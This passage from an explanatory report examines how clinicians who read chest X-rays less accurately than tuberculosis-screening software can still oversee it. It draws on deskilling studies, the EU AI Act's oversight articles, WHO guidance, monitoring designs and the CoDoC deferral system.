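Staff in Tondo described learning from the software more than losing skill to it. Phillips and colleagues interviewed eight project members, including radiologists and a tuberculosis doctor. Some staff whose jobs had not involved X-rays began looking at them, guided by the software's score and coloured map of suspicious areas. One called the software "very didactic", even for someone with little experience of tuberculosis. Staff said they examined an X-ray more thoroughly when the software disagreed with them.

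They also said that using the software well took training. One person recommended a full course in reading chest X-rays, because the software gives only "colors and the number". These could be hard to reconcile. For example, two X-rays with scores of 94 and 95 had very different color maps, and some low-scoring images had large marked areas.

These are perceptions from early 2023, about three months after the software arrived. That is probably too soon for staff to notice a gradual loss of skill, and people may not notice such a loss in themselves at all.

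A Zambian clinician interviewed for *Early user experience and lessons learned using ultra-portable digital X-ray* considered the patient's history first, then read the image, and looked at the software's score last. This order keeps up the practice of reading unaided. All six pilot sites in the study had used the software for less than a year. Some radiologists and clinicians feared that it would replace them, while a research director in Viet Nam hoped it would support less experienced radiologists.

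The Stop TB Partnership's survey of people running X-ray screening found no such fear. *User perspectives on the use of X-rays and computer-aided detection for TB* (Barrett, Creswell and colleagues, 2022) reports responses from 32 people in 19 countries, including 19 people who used the software. But only four respondents were clinicians and 19 were managers, so most did not have reading skills or jobs at risk. Three of the 19 users said interpreting the results was a major challenge. Some had seen colleagues treat a score as a diagnosis, and others had seen colleagues distrust it.

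Creswell and colleagues also report that some clinicians doubted the software, while others relied too much on high scores and diagnosed tuberculosis without laboratory proof. Neither the interviews nor the survey tested how well anyone read X-rays.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of deskilling. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They then used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after it was introduced.

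The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, the figure was 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The estimated drop was six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

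The doctors' workload also grew. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, partly because Poland had suspended its national screening programme and they could take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), a collection of expert reactions, Venet Osmani suggests that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even without AI. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months; the doctors may instead have changed their habits.

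The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop. Part of that drop may be chance, because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three. The average number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change.

Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. The difference could be due to chance. If it was real, either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the pace of work.

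The letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) responds to the study with another interpretation, "skill reallocation". Doctors may spend less effort searching for growths when the AI does this reliably, and more on other parts of the examination, such as making sure they see the whole bowel wall. This shift is harmless as long as doctors can still manage when the AI fails. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials must now establish whether the effect is real.

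People who expect help from AI may try less hard even if their skill is unchanged. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI, and another in which people looking for breast cancer on mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Someone reading X-rays for tuberculosis could do worse for the same reason on their first day with the software, before losing any skill.

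### A Norwegian trial with three phases

A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

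| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI than before it. But the results are consistent with a drop of about five percentage points in either group, which is close to the drop in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest change.

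The two studies also measured doctors' unaided work at different points. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors work without AI again. If so, the Polish study is the better guide for tuberculosis clinics, because they use the software every day and their readers need to work unaided at short notice when it fails or gives a doubtful result.

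Colonoscopy is only a rough comparison with reading X-rays. The doctor has to steer a camera and watch a moving picture for several minutes, and can miss a growth during a lapse of attention. An X-ray is a still image that the reader can look at again.

### Can people learn from the software?

Clinicians might also gain skill from the software, since seeing thousands of marked X-rays could teach them what to look for. In Viet Nam's district facilities, physicians accepted more of the software's flags as training went on, either because they read X-rays better or because they deferred more.

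The share with tuberculosis among the flagged people whom physicians agreed to test also rose. This suggests that the physicians were reading X-rays better, because accepting flags indiscriminately should have lowered that share. But the same rise could have occurred without better reading if physicians deferred only to the software's highest scores, or if the facilities that joined later had sicker patients.

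Physicians also marked fewer X-rays that the software had not flagged, down from 4.3 to 2.7 per 100. This fits both explanations, because physicians would mark fewer of these X-rays if they were making fewer false calls or if they were deferring to the software. If they were improving, a growing share of the people they still marked should have had tuberculosis, but only ten did in the nine months, too few to show a trend.

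Some readers do defer to the software. The radiologist in Tondo ticked the software's findings without agreeing with them, and the records would have shown agreement. Allan Tucker, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that someone who overrules an AI may later have to defend that decision, so agreeing can seem less risky.

The Norwegian trial suggests that doctors don't automatically learn from working with AI. The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had AI, but afterwards they did about as well as before, after adjusting for which doctor did each examination. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster after the AI was introduced, while the weaker ones showed no significant change. Doctors may improve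 over three years anyway, so the AI may not have caused all of the improvement. If tuberculosis readers respond in the same way, those who most need to learn may benefit least from AI.

What staff learn also depends on whether they check their readings against sputum results or software scores. A sputum result shows whether the patient has tuberculosis, while a score shows only how the software rates the image. A trainee who learns from scores alone may come to mistake old scars for active disease, because the software often makes that mistake. Staff in Tondo avoided at least some of this. They noticed that older people with past lung disease tended to get high scores without having tuberculosis, and the project regularly reviewed how many people tested positive at each score.

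### Better readers who add less

A reader who learns from the software can become more accurate but less useful as a check on it. In the earlier example of parallel reading, the software finds 90 of 100 patients and an independent reader finds 70. Together they find 97, because the reader catches seven of the ten that the software misses.

After a year with the software, the reader has learned to recognise what it flags. Of 100 patients with tuberculosis, the software finds 90. The reader now finds 85 of those 90, but only one of the ten that the software misses. Tested alone, the reader has improved from 70 patients to 86, but the reader and the software together now find only 91.

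This would look like successful training on an ordinary accuracy test. The clinic would have a better reader for days when the software is down, but would have lost most of the second opinion. Detecting that loss requires testing readers separately on the X-rays the software gets wrong.

### A study that could settle it

A country introducing the software in stages could cheaply find out whether staff lose the skill to read X-rays. It would choose at random which clinics get the software first and use the others as a comparison until their turn came. Readers in all the clinics would take a test before the first installations and again every six months, without seeing the software's scores.

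The test X-rays should come from people who all gave sputum, whatever their X-ray looked like, so that the correct answers don't depend on the software or another reader. They should include enough patients the software missed and enough healthy people it flagged. Each round would need new images of similar difficulty, or readers might remember the answers. With 50 tuberculosis patients in a test, the estimate of one reader's sensitivity could be off by about 13 percentage points either way, so the study would need to combine results from dozens of readers.

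| Change compared with clinics without the software | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Worse on all kinds of X-ray | Readers are losing skill |
| Better on all kinds of X-ray | Readers are learning to read better |
| Better where the software is right, worse where it is wrong | Readers are learning its errors |
| No change in the test, but more agreement with the software at work | Readers are deferring to it |

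New staff need a separate comparison, between those who start with the software and those who first learn without it.

People try harder in a test than on a busy afternoon, so the study should also measure everyday reading. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. A tuberculosis clinic can get much the same information without depriving patients of the software. Readers record their own reading before they see the software's score, as the Zambian clinician does informally, and the clinic later compares the reading and the score with the sputum results. If everyone flagged gets a sputum test, these records would show whether readers still recognise the patients the software finds. The clinic would learn little from them about the patients the software misses, so it would still need the periodic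 tests of its readers.

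## Which rules on human oversight assume a more competent overseer?

Few of the main rules openly require the overseer to be better at the task than the machine. The European Union's AI Act requires that people can understand, override and stop a medical AI system, and a clinician who reads X-rays less accurately than the software can do much of this. But the Act's warning against trusting a system too much, with no matching warning against trusting it too little, needs an overseer who reads better than the software. So does any rule that withholds a sputum test until a person has confirmed the software's flag.

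### What the AI Act requires of the overseer

The AI Act applies to makers who put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. It wasn't written for clinics in Zambia or Viet Nam, but some makers of tuberculosis software are European, and a company that builds oversight features for Europe may well ship the same product elsewhere.

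The rules on oversight cover "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. The vast majority meet this condition, including software for diagnostic imaging, according to *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a briefing from the law firm Taylor Wessing.

The main provision, whose current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Makers must also enable those people to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table pairs each of the five with something that a person who reads X-rays less well than the software could do in a tuberculosis clinic.

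| What the overseer must be able to do | What a weaker reader could do |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Learn that the software often flags old scars, and compare this week's share of flags with last month's |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of tuberculosis |
| Stop the system | Suspend the software when a new X-ray machine produces strange scores |
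| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Send someone with a low score and a long-standing cough for a test |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output | Look at the X-ray before looking at the score |

The power to override lets an overseer dismiss the software's positive findings as well as add new ones, although a mistaken dismissal usually does much more harm than a mistaken addition. Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to reverse an output, but not that anyone review every output. A clinic might therefore argue that cancelling sputum tests isn't an "appropriate" power for someone less accurate than the software. The argument is untested because the duty doesn't yet apply to medical devices.

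Article 14's warning about over-reliance is more one-sided. Overseers must be able to stay aware of the danger of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system, but the article doesn't mention the danger of relying on it too little. Dratsch and colleagues showed that over-reliance is a real problem when they misled mammogram readers with false suggestions. But the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI too little weight on average, and those in Henan's township health centres dismissed about 73% of the software's flags.

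Staff who learn only to resist the software may overrule it more often. This is prudent if they are usually right when they disagree with it, but otherwise it is likely to harm patients. Training that met the Act's wording could also teach staff how often the software is right in such disagreements, which would guard against both trusting it too much and overruling it too often.

### The one case where people must confirm

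The Act does require human confirmation for one use of AI. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities on the ground that the requirement is disproportionate. The Act has no such rule for medical devices.

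Even this rule doesn't need reviewers who are better than the machine overall. Reviewers with a veto will remove some false matches as long as they don't make all the machine's mistakes, but they will also reject some true ones. This is worthwhile if acting on a false match does much more harm than missing a true one, as it might if the police arrest an innocent person.

In tuberculosis screening, by contrast, missing a patient usually does more harm than a false flag, because a false flag leads to a sputum test, while a missed patient may get sicker and infect others. Suppose the software flags 90 of 100 people with tuberculosis, and two readers, who each recognise 70% of cases, must both confirm a flag before anyone is tested. If the errors of the software and both readers are independent, only 44 of the 100 are tested. If both readers miss the same people, at most 70 are tested.

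### Competent at what?

The other main provision, the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The article doesn't define competence, so the competence needed depends on the job the hospital assigns. Someone who corrects the software's readings needs to be good at reading X-rays, or at least at recognising which of the software's readings are wrong. Someone who monitors the number of flags and suspends the software when something goes wrong needs some training and the authority to act.

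Several of the hospital's other duties need no skill at reading X-rays either. It must monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and stop using the system without undue delay if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. If the logs contain the software's scores, the hospital can compare them with its staff's decisions to learn how often staff overrule the software. For people who get a laboratory test, it can also use the results to check whether the staff or the software was right.

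The hospital can organise its own staff, but it must also follow the maker's instructions for use. If these require a radiologist to confirm every flag, the hospital has to find one. A company that fears blame for the software's mistakes has some reason to write such an instruction. The hospital could then be bound by a rule that assumes a more competent overseer, even though the law contains no such assumption.

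### When the duties start

These duties will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed them by a year in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as biometric identification, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027.

Products on the market before the start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Tuberculosis software may lose its exemption when it is updated, if the new version counts as a significant change. Successive versions of CAD4TB gave the same X-rays such different scores that one threshold missed three times as many patients after an update.

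The duties could change again before they apply. Medical device companies had lobbied for a single set of rules. Taylor Wessing reports that the European Parliament proposed moving devices out of the AI Act's main regime, but the final compromise left them in. A separate proposal to revise the device laws, dated 16 December 2025 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), would also amend the AI Act's list of covered product laws. According to Taylor Wessing, it would make the device laws the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent.

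The amended Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. These guidelines could settle whether a hospital may choose an overseer who is good at spotting malfunctions but not at reading X-rays.

### WHO's two positions

In March 2021 WHO accepted software in place of human readers for tuberculosis screening. Three months later it published general guidance on AI in health. The first principle in that guidance is to protect human autonomy, because people must "remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions" (UN News, *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide*, 2021).

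The two conflict if every referral for a sputum test is a medical decision that a person must make. But the guidance allows a looser reading. Diplomatic Courier's *WHO issues guidelines for ethical AI in health sector* reports that the guidance suggests people can exercise control by choosing which health decisions to use AI for and by varying how much discretion staff have. A tuberculosis programme makes this kind of choice when it picks a product, sets a threshold and decides to test everyone the software flags. A person still decides on treatment after the laboratory result.

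Oversight works better for people the software flags than for those it doesn't. A flagged person gets a laboratory test and then sees a clinician, and either step can correct a false alarm. People with low scores and no symptoms may go home without further checks, so the software's answer is final in practice. Requiring a human reader to check the flagged X-rays would do nothing for them, even though it looks like more human control.

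The screening programme also needs real control over the software. In the same guidance, WHO warns that systems trained mainly on data from rich countries may perform poorly elsewhere, UN News reports. A programme can act on this warning if it can test the software on local patients and adjust the threshold. It has much less control if only the manufacturer can change the threshold, or if an update changes the scores without notice. Then WHO's two positions are hard to reconcile, whether or not a radiologist looks at each image.

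### Signing the report and ordering the test

WHO's tuberculosis recommendation is conditional, so countries can still require a human reader. The most important question for patients is whether they need that reader's signature before they can have a sputum test.

The Philippine regulator's rules meant that the mobile vans with software still needed a radiologist, but people the software flagged could give sputum without waiting for the radiologist to read their X-rays. The later project in Manila also separated the two steps, and radiologists still wrote reports on the flagged X-rays. A country can therefore require a doctor's name on every report without delaying sputum tests.

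In India, the Delhi programme appears to have sent people whose X-rays the software flagged straight to a molecular test. Health officials helped publish the programme's results, so the arrangement evidently had some official acceptance. That doesn't mean Indian law lets software issue an X-ray report, which is a separate matter from deciding who gives a sputum sample.

In Viet Nam's district facilities, a flagged person got a test only if a physician agreed. The project that ran the facilities chose this rule, and its mobile vans used a different one, so such rules can come from a programme's protocol as well as from a statute.

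### Responsibility without control

Ben Green, the best-known critic of oversight requirements, examined policies for government algorithms in a 2022 paper. He argued that these policies rest on an unexamined assumption that "people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making". In his view, they make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result", since there is always a person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

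Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) take up this criticism in *Humanwashing*. They use the term, modelled on "greenwashing", for language that makes a system look safe by mentioning a human in the loop without explaining what the human does. The phrase "human in the loop" comes from control engineering, where sensors sent information to a person, who sent instructions back to the machine. A system that classifies cases usually has no such return path, and keeping someone "in the loop" may only mean keeping them informed.

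Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in European data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". An organisation may therefore avoid having to provide these protections by adding a person to the process, however little that person does.

Tuberculosis screening shows both problems. The radiologist in Manila who ticked the software's findings without agreeing with them added a name to the record without giving a second opinion. Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The file may show which physician wrongly dismissed a flag, but if a manager sets the threshold too high, the missed patients look like ordinary negative results with nobody's name attached.

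In the British breast screening study, human review spared thousands of healthy women a recall, though it also missed cancers that the first reader and the AI had detected. Wilson and colleagues therefore go too far in repeating Green's view that there is no empirical evidence that human oversight brings improvement. The physicians in Viet Nam also had a large effect, since they overturned most of the software's flags. The fault was that nobody measured whether their oversight helped patients.

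*Humanwashing* is a conceptual paper without new data, but it proposes a sensible check, which is to ask, whenever someone mentions a human in the loop, what effect that person has on the decisions and what evidence there is for it.

### Reasons that don't depend on reading better

Defenders of human oversight can accept much of this and still want a person involved. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) argue that a person can take over when a system fails, catch harmful outputs, and be held accountable for decisions that affect people's lives.

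An overseer needs little diagnostic skill to take over after an obvious failure. A nurse can see, for example, that the software has flagged every patient that morning. Other failures, such as an update that makes the software miss more patients with tuberculosis, are harder to notice.

Appeals don't require someone who reads X-rays better than the software either. A woman with a low score who has been coughing for a month can ask for a sputum test, and a health worker with the authority to order one can agree without looking at her X-ray. Physicians in Viet Nam's mobile vans found patients in much the same way.

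WHO's general guidance also calls for valid informed consent, as the Asian Development Bank notes in its summary of the principles. Someone has to explain that a computer will read the X-ray and that a low score doesn't rule out disease. The man in Manila who thought the computer could detect all his illnesses had misunderstood what he was agreeing to. The AI Act's rules on informing people are weaker than its rules on overriding the software. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but only for uses that the Act lists separately, not for systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

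Accountability is the most contested of these reasons, since critics complain that institutions use it to find someone to blame. Faas and colleagues describe four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, which help to separate fair blame from unfair. The overseer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the risks, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. The physicians in Viet Nam's district facilities had the power to intervene, but they never learned which of the people they dismissed were ill, and they may not always have looked at the software's result. A programme manager who sets the threshold and sees the laboratory's results comes closer to meeting all four conditions, so it is fairer to hold the manager responsible for missed patients.

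Even people who know the subject well can find it hard to check a machine case by case. In workshops, Faas and colleagues asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that had graded students' answers. The experts had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and didn't measure how many errors the experts caught, so they are evidence of what the work is like rather than how well people do it.

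Most of the AI Act's duties, and WHO's principle of human control, make sense on these grounds even if the overseer is the weaker reader. The same grounds don't justify a rule that a reader must confirm a flag before the patient gets a sputum test. Suspending the software deals with a gross failure, an appeal adds tests rather than cancelling them, and neither consent nor accountability requires anyone to withhold a test. The rule needs another justification, such as a shortage of tests. A clinic with far too few tests for the people flagged has good reason to let a radiologist choose who gets them. But that is rationing, and the clinic should attribute the patients it misses to the shortage rather than record the radiologist's choices as corrections of the software.

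## How can a weaker reader oversee a stronger one?

Someone who reads X-rays less well than the software can still oversee it by checking laboratory results and watching for sudden changes in the numbers, neither of which requires a second opinion on the X-ray. The several ways to organise this work differ in which mistakes they catch and how many sputum tests they use.

A hypothetical programme that screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have tuberculosis, makes them easier to compare. The software flags 1,500 people, including 85 of the patients, and clears the other 8,500, including the remaining 15 patients. Testing everyone it flags takes about 18 tests per patient found.

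### Staff who can add tests but not cancel them

In the simplest design, everyone the software flags gets a sputum test, and staff can refer anyone else they are worried about for one. These referrals can catch some of the 15 missed patients, especially those with symptoms, and a mistaken referral leads to only one unnecessary test.

The number of tests needed to find a patient depends on why staff add people for testing. In Viet Nam's mobile vans, physicians who added people based on symptoms and risk factors needed about 34 tests to find each patient whose X-ray a radiologist had read as negative. In the district facilities, physicians who added people whose X-rays looked suspicious to them needed 72. A programme short of tests could allow each team a fixed number of additions a day and review the results every month. If people added because of their X-rays keep testing negative, the team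 can reserve its allowance for people with symptoms.

A ban on dismissals doesn't guarantee that flagged people get tested. A doctor who thinks a flag is wrong may not try hard to trace a patient who left without giving sputum, and the record will show a missed test rather than a dismissal. Even in the Philippine vans where nobody had to approve the test, 17% of flagged people went without one. The programme therefore has to count the flagged people who have no laboratory result and investigate any site that has far more of them than the others.

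This design also doesn't reduce false alarms, which make up 1,415 of the 1,500 flags in the invented programme. If the laboratory can't handle that many tests, the programme has to raise the threshold.

### Testing people the software cleared

Staff can add people for testing only if they suspect tuberculosis. To learn how many patients the software misses altogether, a programme also has to test some people whom nobody suspects of having it.

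Suppose the programme tests 425 of the 8,500 unflagged people, chosen at random. That is 5% of them, so each of the 15 missed patients has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that the tests find none of the 15 is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%.

Finding no missed patients in the sample would also prove very little. If the software had missed 58 patients, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that the sample contained none of them. The software could therefore find only 59% of patients (85 of 143) and still produce this result.

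For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 15, the programme would need about 1,540 tests, more than it uses on everyone the software flags. (A common shortcut, dividing three by the expected rate of disease, gives 1,700, but it is meant for groups much larger than the sample, and here the sample is a sizeable share of the group.) A programme that screens 10,000 people every few months could instead do 425 tests in each of four rounds and pool the results, which also gives a chance of about 95%.

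Measuring sensitivity precisely takes far more testing. *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* gives 246 as the number of confirmed patients needed to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points. Finding that many in the invented programme would mean testing 24,600 people. Vanobberghen and colleagues point out that national surveys of how common the disease is can supply some of the data. However, these surveys often leave people with clear X-rays and no symptoms untested too.

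The programme can learn much more from the same 425 tests if it chooses people who are more likely to be ill. Suppose the 850 unflagged people with the highest scores include eight of the 15 missed patients. That rate of about 1% is plausible, since one of 53 samples from people just below the threshold in Tondo was positive. Suppose also that a local reader reads the 1,500 flagged X-rays and would dismiss 600 of them, including those of 15 other patients.

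| Who gets the 425 tests | Patients in the group | Patients the tests would find on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged people at random | 15 of 8,500 | 0.75 | 46% |
| Unflagged people just below the threshold | 8 of 850 | 4 | 0.4% |
| People the reader would dismiss | 15 of 600 | 11 | practically zero |

Testing people who score just below the threshold shows whether it is too high. It can't reveal patients with very low scores, such as some people with advanced HIV, so the programme also needs a few tests spread across everyone else. Those few tests give only a rough estimate of how many patients the software missed. If the programme tests 100 of the 7,650 people with lower scores, each patient it finds adds about 77 to the estimate.

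Testing the people a reader dismisses measures the reader's judgement rather than the software's. It costs nothing extra if the programme tests everyone flagged and readers record their disagreements. In the example, acting on the dismissals would have saved 600 tests and missed 15 patients, or 40 tests per missed patient. The programme can compare that ratio with the one it would get by raising the software's threshold, and let the reader dismiss flags only if the reader's ratio is better. Viet Nam's district facilities could not calculate this ratio because they did not test the people physicians dismissed.

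Programmes can also use tests like these to set a threshold by the iterative method that Stop TB Partnership designed with Google. A programme calls back a sample of the people it has screened, including some who scored below the threshold if it has a target sensitivity. Calling people back is a weak point, because those who can't be found or refuse may differ from those who come. Many healthy people also struggle to cough up sputum.

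### Watching the numbers

After a programme sets its threshold, WHO advises it to keep comparing the software's results with human readings and laboratory results, and to monitor what share of X-rays the software reads as abnormal. Stop TB Partnership's list of things to track includes the share of people flagged at each site, the share of them sent for a test and the share of tests that are positive. A clerk can track these shares without looking at an X-ray if each person has a number linking the X-ray to the laboratory result.

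A change in the share of people flagged is often the quickest sign of trouble. Slides from Stop TB Partnership give preliminary results for two versions of CAD4TB at the same threshold of 50. Version 6 found 97% of TB patients and avoided 30% of the Xpert tests needed to test everyone. Version 7 found 90% and avoided 52%. A clinic that updated the software without changing the threshold would see flags fall from about 70 to 48 per 100 people. If it screened 100 people a day, staff could notice the drop on the first day. The share of Xpert tests that came back positive would rise by about a third, which on its own would look like an improvement.

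Smaller changes take longer to detect. If flags in the invented programme fell from 15 to 10 per 100 people, a single day's drop could easily be due to chance. Over a week, 50 flags among 500 people instead of 75 would be hard to dismiss as chance.

The totals can hide a fault in one place. If the programme uses ten X-ray machines equally and one starts producing images that the software flags twice as often, the overall share flagged rises only from 15% to 16.5%, but the count for that machine doubles. Results by score can help the programme choose a threshold. If hardly anyone in the lowest flagged band tests positive, it can consider raising the threshold, as the Tondo team did.

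Staff also need to know which version of the software produced each score so that they can trace a change to its cause. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* calls for records of the software's outputs, its version and what staff did next, and for new checks after every substantial update. The Stop TB Partnership doesn't generally recommend "set and forget", its term for choosing a threshold and keeping it for the whole programme.

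Counting flags takes little effort, but it misses faults that affect few people. If the software began to miss ten more patients with an unusual form of the disease, the invented programme would record 1,490 flags instead of 1,500 and 75 positive tests instead of 85. Both differences are small enough to arise by chance. Only tests on people the software cleared could reveal the problem. Real shifts in the numbers can also have harmless causes, such as the programme moving to a neighbourhood with less tuberculosis.

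### Asking an expert about disagreements

A clinic with its own reader can send a distant specialist only the X-rays on which the reader and the software disagree. In Henan's township health centres this would have been 235 of 3,705 X-rays, or about 6%. In Yichang it would have been about 14%, and almost all of these were X-rays that the software had flagged and the radiologists had not marked. The specialist would have spent most of the time checking whether the radiologists were right to leave them unmarked.

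Software that runs on a remote server makes it easier to get a second opinion, as Creswell and colleagues note, but it needs a stable internet connection to send X-ray files, which are typically 10 to 30 megabytes each. Delay is a bigger problem, since many patients in the Philippines who waited for a radiologist's email never had a test. A clinic can avoid this by collecting sputum from all flagged patients before they leave. The specialist then decides what to do after a negative test, and whether to test people whom only the local reader marked.

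The specialist never sees patients missed by both the reader and the software. There were 44 such patients in Yichang. Specialists also disagree with one another, so a laboratory result, when available, is a better way to settle who was right.

The method works only if local readers form their own view first, because a reader who copies the software's answer will produce no disagreements to send. Hua, Petrina and colleagues (2025), in *Towards human-AI collaboration in radiology*, studied radiologists at an Australian company who made a preliminary diagnosis from the X-ray and then checked it against qXR's result. But the screen showed both images side by side, so a radiologist could look at qXR's result first.

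In Australia it was reasonable for the radiologist to make the final decision. On 126 X-rays, a specialist with over 25 years of experience had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81%, compared with 90% and 70% for qXR. The difference in specificity probably wasn't due to chance, though the difference in sensitivity could be. A clinic can't know whether it resembles the Australian company or a health centre in Henan until it has compared its own readers with the software.

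### Giving each case to whoever reads it better

A clinic can rely on the software for some X-rays and on a person for others. A person who is less accurate overall may still be better at reading some X-rays, and a computer program can try to learn which.

The best-known attempt is CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), which researchers at Google and DeepMind developed with partners. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes it, and *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023. Based only on the software's score for an X-ray, CoDoC either accepts the software's result or passes the X-ray to a clinician. Training it to choose between the two requires the score, a clinician's reading and the true diagnosis for each of a set of past patients.

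In an invented example, 1,000 people score just above the threshold and 20 of them have tuberculosis. The software flags them all. Clinicians reading the same X-rays would clear 600 of the healthy people but miss five of the patients. That avoids 120 unnecessary tests for each patient missed. If the programme considers one missed patient as bad as 50 unnecessary tests, it should let the clinicians decide for this group. Among 1,000 people with very high scores, 200 might have tuberculosis, and the clinicians might clear 300 healthy people but miss 30 patients. That avoids only ten unnecessary tests for each patient missed, so the programme should follow the software for these people.

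Real data contain few patients at any one score, so a rule that fits every fluctuation in the data would work badly on new patients. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores to avoid this.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the X-rays from Dhaka that Qin, Ahmed and colleagues had used to compare five products. They trained the system on X-rays from half of the 23,954 people and tested it on X-rays from the other half. The radiologists on their own had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

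| Product | Software alone: sensitivity, specificity | With CoDoC: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9%, 65.6% | 90.5%, 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5%, 62.5% | 89.3%, 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9%, 67.9% | 90.6%, 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

CoDoC raised specificity with products 1 to 3, with almost no loss of sensitivity. All five products were more accurate than the radiologists, so this is good evidence that a weaker reader can improve on better software when the reader doesn't have to pick which cases to review. CoDoC also raised specificity with products 4 and 5, the two most accurate, but sensitivity fell by about a point. Dvijotham and colleagues did not count that as an improvement, and raising the software's threshold might have had much the same effect.

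They then checked whether a more complex rule could have helped products 4 and 5. They let CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the test data, an unfair advantage that should make it look as good as possible. It still barely improved on the software alone. For these two products, the score contained almost no information about when a radiologist would do better. A system that also used other information, such as the patient's history of tuberculosis, might do better, but the study didn't test this.

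The gains also require a radiologist to read many X-rays. With product 3, the radiologist would read about 260 of every 1,000 X-rays and spare about 50 of every 1,000 healthy people a test. With product 2, the radiologist would read about 270 and spare only 17. This arrangement may suit a city hospital with radiologists on staff and expensive tests, but not a clinic that bought the software because it had no one to read X-rays.

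The study was a simulation in which radiologists had already read every X-ray in the ordinary way, and CoDoC chose which of their readings to use. Radiologists might read X-rays differently if they received only the ones a program selected. If a clinic trained CoDoC on ordinary records, where mainly people suspected of having tuberculosis have a test result, CoDoC would also learn to rely on whoever decided which people to test.

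There seems to be no published account of a tuberculosis programme using CoDoC with patients, although its developers released the code. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still cites it as an example of how to divide work between clinicians and AI, and says that medical routines built for people alone are slow to change. Research continues on the general idea, known as learning to defer, in papers such as *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026).

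### Someone who can stop the software

Every programme also needs a person who can suspend the software, whatever national law requires. The programme should name that person, write down what would trigger a suspension, and decide in advance what staff will do while the software is off. One trigger might be the number of flags from one machine doubling or halving over two days.

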